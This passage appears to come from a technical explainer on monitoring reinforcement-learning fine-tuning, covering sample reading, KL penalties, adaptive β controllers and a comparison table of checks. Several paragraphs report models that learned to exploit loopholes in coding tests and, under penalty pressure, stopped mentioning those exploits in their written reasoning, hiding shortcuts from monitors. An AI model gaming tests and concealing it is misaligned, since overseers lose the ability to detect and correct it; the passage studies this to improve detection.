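People who read samples can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, and they don't need a theory about the reward to do it. One sample would probably have been enough to reveal the 2019 sign flip, but rare faults take much more reading. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a person who reads 20 random samples has an 18% chance of seeing one, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Adding the highest-scoring outputs in each batch improves the odds, because an exploit that the reward model scores highly should be among them. Readers also need the authority to stop the run, as with the Andon cord.

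In a 2026 experiment reported in *Preliminary investigation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on very hard coding problems whose tests had loopholes. The researchers described the loopholes to the model and asked it not to use them, but it learned to use them anyway. The model discussed the exploits in its written reasoning when trained without a KL penalty, but usually did not when trained with a penalty at β = 0.02. The researchers had not expected this difference and found it by reading training samples.

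The result held over three seeds. In one run with a Qwen model, reasoning failed to match behaviour in about 70% of cases without the KL penalty and almost 100% with it. UK AISI favours the explanation that the reference model rarely writes about exploits, so writing about them raises KL. If the policy can use a loophole without writing about it first, it loses no reward by omitting this reasoning. KL on the reasoning was much lower in the runs where the policy hid the exploits, so in this case low KL accompanied reasoning that was less useful to a reader. An adaptive controller could strengthen the effect by raising β, although UK AISI didn't test one.

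Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch. A small penalty for mismatched reasoning almost eliminated it, but UK AISI is unsure whether training on the reasoning this way is safe. The models that discussed their exploits openly also misbehaved about three times as often in other tests.

A second model can do some of the reading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for exploits in the written reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They found this can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, but it depends on the reasoning remaining informative.

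### When training hides the evidence

Google accidentally trained a model to write less about its shortcuts when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of this small run, which did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

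If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, while the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A reader who judged by the vocabulary would have thought the problem was disappearing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's description of a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

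An adaptive controller holds KL steady by changing β, so an engineer can recover much of the lost information from the β curve. In Google's accident, however, the penalty on the reasoning changed the policy itself, so the missing words were not recorded anywhere else. After such a penalty, the engineer has to look for evidence that training did not act on, such as the solutions themselves.

If engineers added any of these checks to the reward, including an evaluator's score, the policy could learn to exploit it too. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's policy, which is to use its monitors' findings to repair training environments but avoid training against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

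### Which faults each check catches

In the table, the controller is on and the checks work as they do in the normal model. "Partly unrelated" means that the reward has normal strength but partly measures the wrong thing from the start of the run.

| Check | Tripled reward | Sign flipped from the start | Sign flipped mid-run | Partly unrelated reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β curve | yes | no | brief dip | no | almost none |
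| Healthy β on a copy | yes | no | no, once settled | no | extra training |
| KL between checkpoints | no | only against a trusted run | yes | only against a trusted run | storage |
| Implied reward | yes, from its size | yes | yes | yes, with enough pairs | a few hundred labelled pairs |
| Independent evaluator | no | yes | yes | yes | evaluator calls |
| Reading samples | no | yes | yes | if the fault is visible | staff time |

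The evaluator and the readers don't detect a tripled reward because the controller cancels its effect, leaving the outputs as good as intended. The β curve and the implied reward are a good pair to start with, since together they cover all four faults with little effort. But the implied reward relies on the optimal-policy formula, and the evaluator and readers don't, so an important run should also use at least one of them.

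### Whether to keep the controller

The best argument for the controller, made in 2019, is still that it makes runs comparable. Suppose an engineer compares two equally accurate reward models, one with scores 1.5 times as spread out as the other's. With β fixed at 0.224, the policy trained on the narrower scores settles at a KL of 10 nats and a true reward of 4.47, while the policy trained on the wider scores settles at 22.5 nats and 6.71. The second reward model looks 50% better only because its scores are more spread out. With the controller, both policies settle at 10 nats and a true reward of 4.47.

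The controller also limits how far a policy can move if the reward becomes too strong, which protects the policy's fluency and probably its older skills. This protection matters most in unmonitored runs, but it depends on a correct KL reading and a working penalty. If either is faulty, the controller can shrink β to almost nothing or increase it without limit, whereas a fixed β stays at the value the engineer chose.

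With β fixed, a stronger reward shows up in the KL curve, which engineers already watch. In an adaptive run, the β curve contains nearly the same information, so switching to a fixed β mainly helps a team that monitors only KL.

The controller is worth keeping for experiments that compare reward models or training methods. For a long run meant to produce a finished model, a reasonable compromise is to use the controller in a short pilot run with a trusted reward, then fix β at the value it finds. KL will vary more between seeds with a fixed β, but that matters less when there is only one run to judge.

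An engineer who wants to keep the controller for the long training run can limit β to a narrow band around the pilot's value of 0.224. With a ceiling of 0.336, 50% above that value, the controller could still adjust for ordinary variation between seeds. If a bug tripled the reward, β would stop at the ceiling and KL would rise to 40 nats, which would trigger the usual KL alarm.
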